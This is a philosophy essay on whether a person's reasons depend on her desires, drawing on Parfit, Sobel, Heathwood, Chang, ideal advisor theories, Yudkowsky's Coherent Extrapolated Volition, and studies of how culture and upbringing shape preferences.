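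Michael Smith tries to derive the reason to avoid agony from the nature of rationality. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, he defends the view that something is desirable if a fully informed and rational version of the person would want it. He thinks being rational involves two capacities, one for forming beliefs on the basis of reasons and one for achieving what one desires. These can conflict, as when someone believes she is healthy because she wishes she were. Smith argues that a fully coherent mind would therefore need a dominant desire not to interfere with either capacity, now or later, in itself or in anyone else. Agony prevents people from using both capacities. So a fully rational person would want to avoid future agony, which makes avoiding it desirable and so gives everyone a reason to avoid it.

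Smith concludes that Parfit overlooks a distinction between what subjectivists assume and what they can derive. That is fair, but the derivation gives an odd explanation of why agony matters, namely that it stops a person from thinking or pursuing her aims. An hour under general anaesthetic does the same. If this were the only consideration, she would have just as much reason to avoid the anaesthetic as an hour of agony. Most people have an ordinary desire not to suffer, which explains the difference, but Smith's argument needs to work for someone who lacks that desire.

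### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays raises a similar problem. If he is irrational even though he knows the facts, it seems we must be criticising what he wants, which a subjectivist isn't supposed to do.

Smith argues that the man's arbitrary distinction between days makes his desires less coherent and unified than other people's. Parfit replies that someone who prefers the less painful of two ordeals also draws a distinction, and nobody calls that arbitrary. The man's distinction is arbitrary because an ordeal's being on a Tuesday, unlike its being less painful, is no reason to prefer it. But anyone who says this is already making a claim about which facts give people reasons to want things.

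This seems to be a good objection to Smith. A person who loves every instrument except the bagpipes has less unified tastes than one who loves them all, but we don't think she is less rational. We can't tell from the unity of someone's tastes which exceptions are acceptable.

Sobel's principle gives subjectivists a simpler answer. In Parfit's story, the man minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. He will then have a reason to escape it, so he has a reason on Monday to prevent it. The subjectivist needs to claim only that the man will care about the pain on Tuesday, not that Tuesdays are unimportant.

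Sharon Street instead defends the indifferent man. She calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics". *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) reports her view that philosophers describe such people in too little detail to support any conclusion. Once we fill in the details, she argues, either the strange desire does give the person reasons or we find that we can't conceive of him after all, and neither result harms subjectivism.

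Some of the details are puzzling. A minute before midnight on Monday, the man is calm about a torture session that is about to begin, and two minutes later he is terrified. On Wednesday he presumably remembers it with horror, and then he cheerfully books another session for the following week. It is hard to say what he thinks he is doing. He would be easier to understand if he saw Tuesday's suffering as a test of character and was proud of it afterwards. But then he would care about something besides the day of the week, which Parfit's man doesn't.

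Street is right that intuitions about barely described people are weak evidence. But we don't need to know the man's whole biography to imagine him choosing agony over mild pain merely because the agony will come on a Tuesday, and even one such choice looks like a mistake.

### Radios, mud and grass

In other cases, someone wants something yet seems to have no reason to pursue it. Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news. Quinn can't see how this state gives him any reason to turn on radios. If desires are just dispositions to act, then the state is a desire, so some desires don't give reasons. And if this desire gives no reason, it's hard to see what more other desires could have that would give one.

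*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) suggests they could add a distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who badly wants to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance asking for company, and who goes to see him with a sinking heart. Gosling wanted to make the visit in the sense that he freely chose it over the walk. In another sense he didn't want to go at all, since only the walk appealed to him. Quinn's man wants to turn on radios only in the first sense. Heathwood compares this to how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays to win without finding victory attractive.

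Heathwood uses the distinction to defend a theory of well-being in which only the satisfaction of real attractions makes a life go better. He isn't a subjectivist about reasons, but a subjectivist could borrow the distinction and say that only attractions give reasons. She could then handle the radio case, but she might have trouble with the depressed acquaintance. If the visit has no appeal for Gosling, she seems forced to say that he has more reason to take his walk. Perhaps she could also count his aversion to leaving the man alone. But if he acts purely from a cold sense of duty, it is hard to see how she could explain his reason to go.

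Suppose someone wants something pointless. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a person who wants a saucer of mud, and John Rawls a man who wants to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. They may want these things very strongly without having made any factual mistake. If these things still aren't worth pursuing, wanting something isn't enough to make it worth pursuing.

Bruckner discusses these cases as objections to desire theories of well-being. He proposes that satisfying a desire makes a person's life go better if and only if she could, when asked, describe its object in a way that lets others see what appeals to her about it. He calls such a description a desirability characterisation, following Anscombe. Someone who wants to watch the sunset passes if she says that the colours are gorgeous, but not if she can only say that she was brought up to watch it and does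 so out of habit. The grass-counter passes if he can explain that counting calms him, or that he loves getting an exact answer. The man with the saucer fails because he has nothing to say about the mud.

Bruckner warns that moving between claims about well-being and claims about reasons is risky, but a subjectivist about reasons might be tempted to use the same test. It would explain why the two men seem different. The more we learn about what the grass-counter sees in counting, the more natural it is to say that he has a reason to go to the park.

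The test makes a person's good depend on what other people can understand. If Ana lived in a village where nobody could appreciate music, she might explain everything she loves about Schubert and her neighbours might still not understand why she wants to play. It would be strange if their failure to understand affected whether playing was good for her. The test could require only that suitably sensitive people would understand, but then the subjectivist has to say who is suitably sensitive without assuming that Schubert is worth hearing.

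### Matters of taste

Subjectivism is most plausible for choices such as which ice cream to order. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, points out that even setting aside health and price, some people have more reason to order chocolate and others strawberry. The obvious explanation, as with Ronnie and Bradley's party, is that different people want different things, since it isn't credible that one flavour is simply better.

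Sobel prefers Diet Coke to Diet Pepsi and can't think of any further fact that would justify the preference. Joseph Raz suggests that a desire with no independent support is an alien impulse without authority. Sobel finds it hard to believe that Raz would say this about a preference between soft drinks.

These cases are a problem only for what Sobel calls strong objectivism, the view that desires never or almost never ground reasons. A weak objectivist can accept that desires settle which drink to order but not whether to enter a grossly unequal relationship. But if desires ground reasons for choosing an ice cream flavor, subjectivists can ask why they don't ground reasons for other choices too.

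Strong objectivists such as Parfit and T. M. Scanlon answer that your reason to order chocolate is that you will enjoy it, and that wanting it is only evidence that you will. Sobel responds with a dilemma about what enjoyment is. If it is a particular feeling, like pins and needles, someone could be indifferent to it, and it would be mysterious why she had any reason to seek it. If instead an experience is enjoyable because the person wants to be having it, the objectivist's explanation depends on desire after all.

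Heathwood accepts that enjoyment involves desire. The sound of fingernails on a blackboard is unbearable to some people and doesn't bother others, and it is hard to believe either group is mistaken. So the unpleasantness seems to lie in their attitudes rather than in the sound.

But he denies that this makes desire the source of the reason. The whole state of enjoyment, the taste together with the desire to be having it, gives you the reason, and a whole can matter even when its parts don't. He compares this to knowledge. If knowledge is valuable, you have a reason to read the newspaper. Truth is a part of knowledge, since nobody can know something that isn't true, but it doesn't follow that you have a reason to make just any proposition true. The timing also doesn't fit subjectivism, at least in its simplest version, because the desire that matters is the one you will have while eating,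 not the one you have while queueing.

This account is persuasive for ice cream, and probably for many larger pleasures. But you have a reason to order chocolate only because you happen to be someone who will like it, and no fact about chocolate makes you right to like it. An objectivist who accepts this concedes that some reasons are mind-dependent. She can still say that they aren't arbitrary, because enjoyment is a good state to be in, and that you can be wrong about them, because you may have forgotten how sickly the chocolate was last time.

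### When reasons run out

Kay, an objectivist, doubts in *When Reasons Run Out* that enjoyment explains every such case. You might know that you would enjoy two harmless activities equally and still find one attractive and the other repellent. Or you might have to choose between two equally deserving candidates for a job. It seems sensible to choose the option that appeals to you, even when it won't bring you more pleasure.

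Kay calls a choice permissive when your reasons don't require any particular option, perhaps because they are equally strong or because the options are too different to compare. He first considers the idea that choosing what you favour is a useful way to settle such choices. Without some method, you might starve because you couldn't choose between two equally good dinners. But tossing a coin would work just as well. So would always picking the option that repels you, if you could do it as easily, and that policy seems perverse.

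Kay therefore proposes that rationality sometimes permits a person to choose an option solely because she favours it. Rationality normally requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do. The permission applies when a person believes that there is nothing in particular she ought to do, or when she can't rationally form a belief about what she ought to do. It doesn't give her a reason, and she can't use it to justify doing something that she knows is worse.

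Suppose a reliable source tells you that two cars differ only in colour, and you buy the blue one because you like blue. In fact it uses far more fuel than the other, which matters to you. You bought the wrong car but weren't irrational, and Kay's permission explains why.

A subjectivist might say that favouring an option is just a weak reason to choose it, which settles the matter only when other reasons are evenly balanced. Kay replies that it also settles choices between options that can't be compared, where the other reasons aren't evenly balanced and a small extra one wouldn't obviously decide the choice. This is a fair reply, but his own view has a gap. He says that people need some rational basis for choosing when their beliefs about what they ought to do can't provide one. A coin toss could be such a basis too, so we still need to know why following attraction is more rational than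 tossing a coin. Subjectivists can answer that being attracted to something is a reason to choose it.

Ruth Chang accepts that answer but remains an objectivist about everything else. On her hybrid view, the drowning child gives every bystander a reason to wade in, whatever they want, while your fondness for chocolate can give you a reason to order it. In later work, Chang argues that when the options themselves provide no decisive reason, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them.

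The hybrid view fits what most people would say about both the pond and the ice cream, but it needs an account of how to weigh the two kinds of reason against each other. Heathwood notes that worries about comparing them might lead someone who accepts some desire-based reasons to accept no other kind. Chang must also answer a version of Quinn's question by saying which desires give reasons and why the urge to turn on radios doesn't.

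### The regress

Ana's friend may still be unhappy with her starting point. If he asks why she practises, she can say that she wants to play well on Saturday, and if he asks why she wants that, she can say that she wants a concert career. If he keeps asking, she will eventually have to say that she just wants it.

Heathwood thinks that perhaps the strongest kind of argument against desire-based reasons is that they rest on arbitrary desires. Parfit said that desire-based theories are "built on sand". According to this argument, if a desire is the ultimate basis of a reason, there can't be any reason to have the desire, because that further reason would be the real basis. A desire that nobody has any reason to have is arbitrary, and an arbitrary state can't give anyone a reason.

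Sobel points out that Parfit can't rely on the general principle that a state gives reasons only if there is a reason to be in it. Parfit himself holds that people have no reason to like the sensations they like, but that liking a sensation gives them a reason to have it. The principle would also lead to an endless regress, since whatever supports a state would need support of its own. Heathwood can avoid the first problem because, on his view, the reason comes from enjoyment as a whole and not from the arbitrary desire within it. But this only works for desires that lead to enjoyment.

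In a related argument, Christine Korsgaard claims that the principle that people should take the means to their ends has authority only if something gives the ends authority. If Ana merely happens to have the aim of becoming a pianist, then when the scales get boring she could either keep practising or drop the aim, and it is unclear why practising would be more rational.

Korsgaard also argues that subjectivists can't accept this principle as binding on everybody and then reject others. Sobel replies that having a reason to achieve an end partly consists in having a reason to take the means, so no separate principle is needed. Even if one were needed, following it would serve a person's concerns whatever they were, which isn't true of a principle requiring her to help people in distress. This gives subjectivists a principled reason to accept this principle without accepting the others. But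 Sobel's reply assumes that Ana has a reason to achieve her end, which is what Korsgaard wanted explained.

Donald Hubin accepts that a person's basic desires are an ungrounded starting point, and he doesn't think this is a defect. His view has some merit. If Ana has no reason to love music, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to stop. Her love would be contrary to reason only if something counted against it.

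Objectivists also have to stop giving further reasons at some point. Suppose Ana says music is worth a lifetime's work because it is beautiful, and her friend asks why beauty is worth pursuing. She can say that beauty is just the kind of thing there is reason to want. Heathwood thinks objectivists escape the regress this way, and the reply does at least answer the friend's question, whereas a subjectivist can only say that there is no answer.

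But this answer has no further support either. Two objectivists could disagree about whether counting grass is worth a lifetime's work, and each could claim that their own view is a basic truth. If "arbitrary" means "without further support", both theories rest on something arbitrary. If it means "could easily have been different", desires are more arbitrary than values, because Ana could have grown up loving chess instead, and music would presumably still have been worth just as much.

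Smith hopes to reduce this second kind of arbitrariness by arguing that all fully rational people would share certain desires. Heathwood objects that people would still have no reason to have those desires rather than none. His standard seems too high. If all fully rational people would converge on a desire, it would no longer depend on who raised them, and that dependence is probably what worries Ana's friend.

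### What the theories tell Ana

A subjectivist would tell Ana to work out what she wants, including, if Sobel is right, what she will want later, and to do what best serves those desires. If only attractions count, she should also ask whether playing still appeals to her. After twenty-four years, she might sit down at the keyboard each morning without finding it appealing, much as Quinn's man turns on a radio.

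An objectivist would ask Ana what is good about each life. She has plenty to say about both, since love and music are worth a great deal. Her desires would still matter to an objectivist. Parfit allows that fulfilling a desire can bring pleasure and leaving it unfulfilled can be distressing or distracting, and he counts these effects as reasons. If Ana would be miserable without her partner, that gives her a reason to go, even though wanting to go does not.

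If neither life is better, or Ana can't tell which is, Kay would permit her to choose what she favours. But she favours both, so this permission doesn't help her decide. Chang's later view is more helpful, because on it Ana could commit herself to one of the lives and so gain a reason for it that she didn't have before. She would have to do this without already having most reason to choose that life, which may be uncomfortable for someone who was hoping to discover the right answer.

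In practice, subjectivist and objectivist theories often agree about what people should do. Parfit thinks this is partly because most of what people want is worth achieving. He expects the theories to disagree more about how strong people's reasons are, since people often prefer what is less worth achieving. He thinks they disagree most deeply about whether people have reasons for their desires themselves. If Ana asks whether a concert career deserves to matter to her as much as it does, an objectivist can discuss the music itself. A subjectivist can only ask how the career fits with everything else she cares about, though this may well lead them to discuss the music too, since she cares about it.

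## What a person would want if better informed

Most subjectivists say that what counts is what a person would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly, rather than whatever she happens to want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a case in which this correction looks necessary. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but she doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Marrying him would be bad for her. Someone may also have no wish to try pineapple although she would love it, as with Heathwood's unfamiliar cuisine. Sobel is writing about well-being, but he thinks the same points apply to reasons for acting.

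Loeb (1995) describes full-information theories as a way of joining two intuitions, that a person's good must have some link to what motivates her and that her motivations improve when she understands the facts.

### Three ways to correct a desire

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, a person repeatedly pictures the relevant available facts as vividly as she can, at times when doing so could affect what she wants. Nobody may influence her with rewards, prestige or loaded language. If the woman kept picturing her evenings with her sweetheart as they would really be, she might gradually stop wanting to marry him.

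The test has some odd results. A desire counts as rational if it is so ingrained that no amount of reflection would remove it. Vivid reflection can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who pictured the workings of her stomach at every meal might lose her appetite, but that wouldn't show she had been wrong to enjoy her dinner.

Peter Railton appeals instead to the advice a person's better-informed self would give. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and reasoned without error. In an article on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why the theory needs an adviser. A fully informed self has no wish to look anything up, like the informed self in Sobel's case of the ignorant person who should read up on a subject, but she would still want her ignorant self to do so.

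Smith also appeals to a fully rational self. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), this self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent. Smith expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. Those circumstances can include a person's tastes, so fully rational people needn't all want everyone to order the same drink. But if they would still disagree about what someone exactly like Ana should do, then on Smith's view Ana has no normative reason to do anything. Railton's theory doesn't require this agreement.

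### Why correct desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to make these corrections. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares desires to a watch. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good, it is hard to see what better-informed desires would be more accurate about.

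Subjectivists could answer that idealised desires give more plausible verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs some rationale besides matching the verdicts we already accept. Subjectivists could also point out that people trust their desires more when they know more. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. So if subjectivists appeal to actual desires, they give the woman bad advice, and if they appeal to idealised ones, they seem to borrow from objectivism. Enoch makes an exception for those who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many prominent subjectivists do admit this.

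Sobel's own answer is that informed desires can be accurate about what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order, without having any opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer. Full information is meant to give people what Henry Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Without it, a desire is in a sense for the option as the person falsely imagines it. The woman, for example, wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, but no such marriage is available. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to get particular answers would be unlikely to appeal to an adviser whose opinions are so hard to discover.

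This is a good answer in the woman's case, but it justifies only the requirement that she know what the marriage would be like, not Smith's further requirement that her desires be more coherent. The pineapple case is harder. Someone who has never wanted pineapple has no desire that could be aimed at the wrong thing, so Enoch could still ask why a desire she lacks should count. Sobel replies that a good can suit a person before she wants it. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and they don't regard the desires they form from the answers as alien.

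Donald Hubin avoids the problem by counting only actual intrinsic desires. On his approach, the woman's disappointment would suggest that she never wanted this marriage for its own sake. She may have wanted a happy marriage all along, in which case the facts about her sweetheart only show that marrying him is a bad means to it. Hubin's approach seems simpler than Sobel's when information corrects a mistake about means, but it helps less when information would change what someone wants for its own sake, as a year abroad might do to Ana.

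### Whether one mind could know enough

Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" views. She explains that they are supposed to lift people out of their limited perspectives, so that someone who fully understood her possible lives could compare even very different ones. But it isn't clear that anyone could understand all of them. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Ana's adviser would have to know what it is like to be a fifty-year-old pianist who never left, and also a fifty-year-old emigrant who has half forgotten the repertoire. Understanding either life from the inside may make it impossible to see the other as Ana would if she were living it.

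One suggestion is that the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before beginning the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. According to crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel argued in 1994 that this wouldn't work, because suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her insane. He also worried that an adviser used to near-perfection might think the actual person better off dead, much as someone might think the same of her own life after severe brain damage. Finally, a person's outlook changes with age, so Ana at thirty and Ana at fifty would have different advisers, who might disagree.

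Even if such an adviser could exist, Ana might reasonably ask why she should listen to the adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, reports Rosati's argument that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reports Rosati's objection that the theories identify a person with her current motivations, though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. Ana's adviser could then consider her ideal of being a serious musician, but this doesn't settle how much weight the ideal should get against her other motivations.

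### Choosing the procedure

The order in which people receive information can also change how it affects them. Suppose Ana learns everything relevant to her choice, one fact at a time. If she starts with life abroad, she may come to see the concert circuit as confining, and this may affect how she interprets what she later learns about it. If she starts with the music, she may instead come to see the move as running away. She could end up with the same knowledge either way, but want different things depending on the order in which she learned it.

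Perhaps most orders would lead to the same desires. Even if they don't, there may be some things that almost no informed version of Ana would want. If nearly all of these versions would hate practising law, Ana has good grounds for not going to law school, however much they disagree about the piano. But this doesn't help her choose between the two lives she is considering.

Someone also has to decide which facts and what kind of reflection count. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argues that we can't choose between possible idealisations without considering their results, and that doing so requires an independent standard. Sobel thinks the aim of an accurate forecast can guide the choice. That aim rules out hypnosis and propaganda, but it doesn't obviously settle whether Ana should reflect calmly or while her partner is packing.

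Ana could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as torn about this as about her career, and her views about how to reflect may be mistaken too. Letting her informed self choose would be circular, because she has to know which procedure makes her informed before she can know what that self would choose. Nor is it enough that people approve of a procedure after going through it, since people indoctrinated by cults often approve of what was done to them.

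Full information might also leave Ana undecided. Suppose she knows everything relevant, is still torn, and asks what she should do. Telling her to do whatever she would choose if she knew everything doesn't help, because she already knows everything. She would have to make up her mind, perhaps by committing herself to one of the lives, as Chang suggests. A theory that appeals to desires that simply arise in her can avoid this problem, but only if the facts leave her with a clear desire. If even the informed Ana would have to make a choice of her own, it is less clear why the actual Ana should defer to that choice instead of making one now.

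### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar correction as a goal for a superintelligent AI system. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him, and in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

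The system would model human minds and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where the predicted wishes agree. The wish to be a better person can overrule a present desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. If Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky wouldn't count the plan as part of Fred's volition.

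How strongly people hold a wish matters as well as how many hold it. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky would give a wish more weight if people support it with stronger emotions or with "more settled philosophy". In Ana's case these two criteria seem to favor different wishes, since her feelings about the move are more intense but her commitment to music is more settled.

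He also describes three ways in which a prediction can be unreliable, though he calls them ad hoc:

- *Spread.* The person's future wishes are unpredictable.
- *Muddle.* Her wishes are inconsistent, as when she would complain whether or not she got a banana.
- *Distance.* It would be hard to explain the result to her as she is now.

All three reduce a wish's influence, and they do so faster for wishes to make something happen than for wishes to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but may not be one to encourage anyone to eat more. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely.

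He sets a much stricter limit for people. A helpful friend normally shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to if she heard the explanation. So a friend who believes a wiser Ana would stay can tell her so, but shouldn't hide her passport.

Yudkowsky meant this only as an initial procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. That partly answers the worry about who chooses it, because the system could correct some of the programmers' mistakes. But he accepts that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He would be content with any of these results as long as it was a nice place to live. This is open to Enoch's objection, because "nice" seems to be a standard from outside the procedure.

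### Which objections carry over

crazy88 and the co-author argue that Sobel's objections threaten Yudkowsky's proposal less than they threaten a theory of value. A definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, whereas an AI system only needs to find out what people value accurately enough. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea they adapt from Bostrom. This gives her disagreeing selves a way to reach a decision, and nobody has to live every life and forget it. But no member would have enough experience to compare all the lives, and if most of those lives would drive her mad, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly mad. They are also less sure that it answers the worry about being better off dead.

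A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently Yudkowsky himself, suggests that this last worry comes from the way people evaluate losses, which typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. A coherent volition would compare outcomes directly, so it wouldn't treat an ordinary life as a terrible loss. He also doesn't want his volition to treat the craving that heroin would cause as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge possible future experiences by his current values. This gives a sensible answer about heroin, but it relies on the current values that better information was supposed to improve.

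Yudkowsky later became more cautious about using the proposal. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes it as far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI system. Even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem value-laden. If people's extrapolated wishes disagree about pizza toppings, the system should leave toppings alone. If they agree on nothing, he thinks the programmers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should think again, so here too he judges the procedure partly by its results.

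Thomas Cederborg criticized one version of the parliament, in which each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose that 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and could make the future 100 times as bad as the others could make it good. If a good future is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from refusing to negotiate. They would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for not being harmed. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

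### What correction would do for Ana

Better information might well change what Ana wants most. She has wanted to move for only a year and, like the woman with her sweetheart, she may not know whether she and her partner could live together happily. She knew almost nothing about concert careers when she was six, but she has had twenty-four years to learn. So she is perhaps more likely to learn something surprising about the move than about the piano. This is only a rough guess, because she never seriously considered another career and so may never have looked closely at what this one is like at fifty. And if her desire to play survived Brandt's therapy, that could be because playing suits her or just because the desire is so ingrained.

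If the relationship is sound and the career is as good as Ana hopes, she could still want both when better informed. Railton's adviser might still prefer one of the lives for her, but another version of Ana who had learned the same facts in a different order might prefer the other.

Ana can't consult any of these advisers, but she can make smaller corrections that she would readily accept. She could spend a few months abroad with her partner, or ask older pianists what they regret. She could also ask her parents how she came to play, although it isn't obvious how their answer should affect what she wants now.

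## Desires shaped by upbringing, class and culture

Suppose Ana asks her parents how she came to play. They tell her that they chose the piano before she was born, sat her at one before she could read, and made her give up volleyball at eleven to protect her hands. Her older brother had started on the violin, but they let him stop after two miserable years. Ana may now wonder whether the career was ever her own idea. But if this is a reason to distrust her desire, most people probably have a similar reason to distrust theirs.

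### Evidence that societies shape preferences

The division of Germany let economists study how a political system affects what people want. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The sample included about 11,400 responses from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state", after controlling for income, education, occupation and family size.

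The gap was larger among people who had lived longer under communism. East Germans born after 1975 were 3 points more likely than West Germans of the same age to favour the state providing security in old age, compared with 49 points among those born in or before 1930. The gap also narrowed between 1997 and 2002, mostly because individuals changed their answers, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

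That now looks too optimistic. When the survey repeated the question in 2017, East Germans still leaned more towards the state, and those who had answered in all three years were not measurably closer to West Germans than in 2002. On two of the five questions, young adults born after reunification favoured the state more if they had an East German parent, while being born in the East made no measurable difference. This suggests that parents pass on such attitudes, but the sample had fewer than 900 people and one of the two results is borderline.

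The two populations may also have differed before communism. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found that left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the future East in December 1924, compared with 25.4% in the future West. About a fifth of East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the regime were probably more likely to leave. Becker and colleagues conclude that communism did affect political preferences but that simple comparisons of East and West may overstate the effect. The later convergence and the link with years spent under communism are harder to explain by pre-existing differences.

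It is less clear that communism changed what people want for its own sake. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine a person's opportunities. Two people who equally want nobody to go hungry could still disagree about the state's role because they have different beliefs about why people are poor.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by observing what people do with real money. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, here worth at least a day's wages. The other player can accept or refuse the division, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who cared only about money, and thought the other player did too,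 would offer as little as possible.

Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum, compared with a typical 40% to 50% in industrialised societies. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average, while students in Los Angeles offered 48% to the same experimenter under the same rules. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 43% of the offers that were 20% or less, but the Tsimane of Bolivia accepted every offer. People offered more in societies where they traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation with people outside the family.

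Offers are an imperfect measure of what people want, since a proposer may be generous only because she expects the other player to refuse a low offer. In three of the societies, the researchers also used a version in which the other player couldn't refuse, and people still gave away between 20% and 32% of the money on average. So at least some of the generosity seems to reflect what people wanted, though three societies are too few to show how much this varies between cultures.

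Class seems to affect tastes too. In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on surveys of about 1,200 people in 1960s France. University teachers were far more likely than manual workers to name Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourite works, and workers were more likely to name *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu thought working-class people came to prefer the plain food and practical furniture they would have had to buy anyway. His surveys show that tastes varied with class, but not that class caused all of the difference.

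Genes also influence preferences, and researchers can estimate by how much by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra similarity between identical twins is probably genetic. Using this method, Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation in how much people give and how much risk they take in experiments. The other 80% includes measurement error and experiences that twins don't share, as well as any effects of upbringing.

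A twin study and meta-analysis by Kettlewell found that family environment affects people's willingness to wait for a reward more than twice as much as it affects their attitudes to risk. So Ana's parents may have had more influence on her patience with years of practice than on her willingness to risk a precarious career.

None of these studies measured lifelong personal aims. Wanting to be a concert pianist is very different from preferring a certain pension system or division of a day's wages, and it could be easier or harder to instil. The percentages also describe differences between people, not how much of one person's desire came from each source. If every family in a town made its children learn the piano, differences in upbringing would explain none of the variation in who wanted to play, even if no child would have wanted to without the lessons. Ana can learn more about the origin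 of her desire from her parents than from any of these studies.

### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers have mostly discussed socially shaped desires as adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options or unjust conditions. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. On Elster's account, being unable to reach the grapes frustrates the fox, and his preferences change in a way that relieves the frustration, without his choosing or noticing the change.

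Other changes in preference can look similar:

- *Character planning.* A person deliberately changes what she wants. If Ana injured her hand, she might set out to enjoy teaching and succeed. Elster thinks this is compatible with autonomy because she is in control of the change.
- *Learning.* If the fox had eaten the grapes and found them sour, he would have a good reason not to want more. Elster suggests checking whether the preference would reverse if the options changed. A fox who has tasted the grapes still won't want them when someone lowers the branch, but a fox with an adaptive preference probably will.
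- *Making the best of hard limits.* A person who can't have what she most wants may choose the best of what is left without changing her ranking. A pianist who takes a job in an insurance office because no orchestra will hire her might still prefer the orchestra.

The fable fits Ana's attitude to volleyball better than her desire to play the piano. If she decided at eleven that volleyball was boring, just after her parents made her stop, that could easily be sour grapes. But her parents gave her the desire to play the piano before she had any desire that competed with it, so she didn't come to it by giving up on something she had wanted more. Elster's account explains much less about desires of that kind.

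### What is wrong with an adaptive preference?

Elster objects to how the fox's new preference forms. It depends on what the fox can reach, not on what the grapes are like, and the fox doesn't control the change. An advantage of this account is that a critic can fault the preference without any view about whether grapes are good for foxes.

Martha Nussbaum objects in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Elster's account faults some reasonable adjustments of desire. Children who want to fly like birds soon drop the idea, and are probably better off for it. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and there was nothing wrong with her adjusting that ambition to her abilities. Elster's account also seems to miss some of the worst cases. Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They seemed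 to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. They had never thought of clean water as something they could expect, so they hadn't talked themselves out of wanting it.

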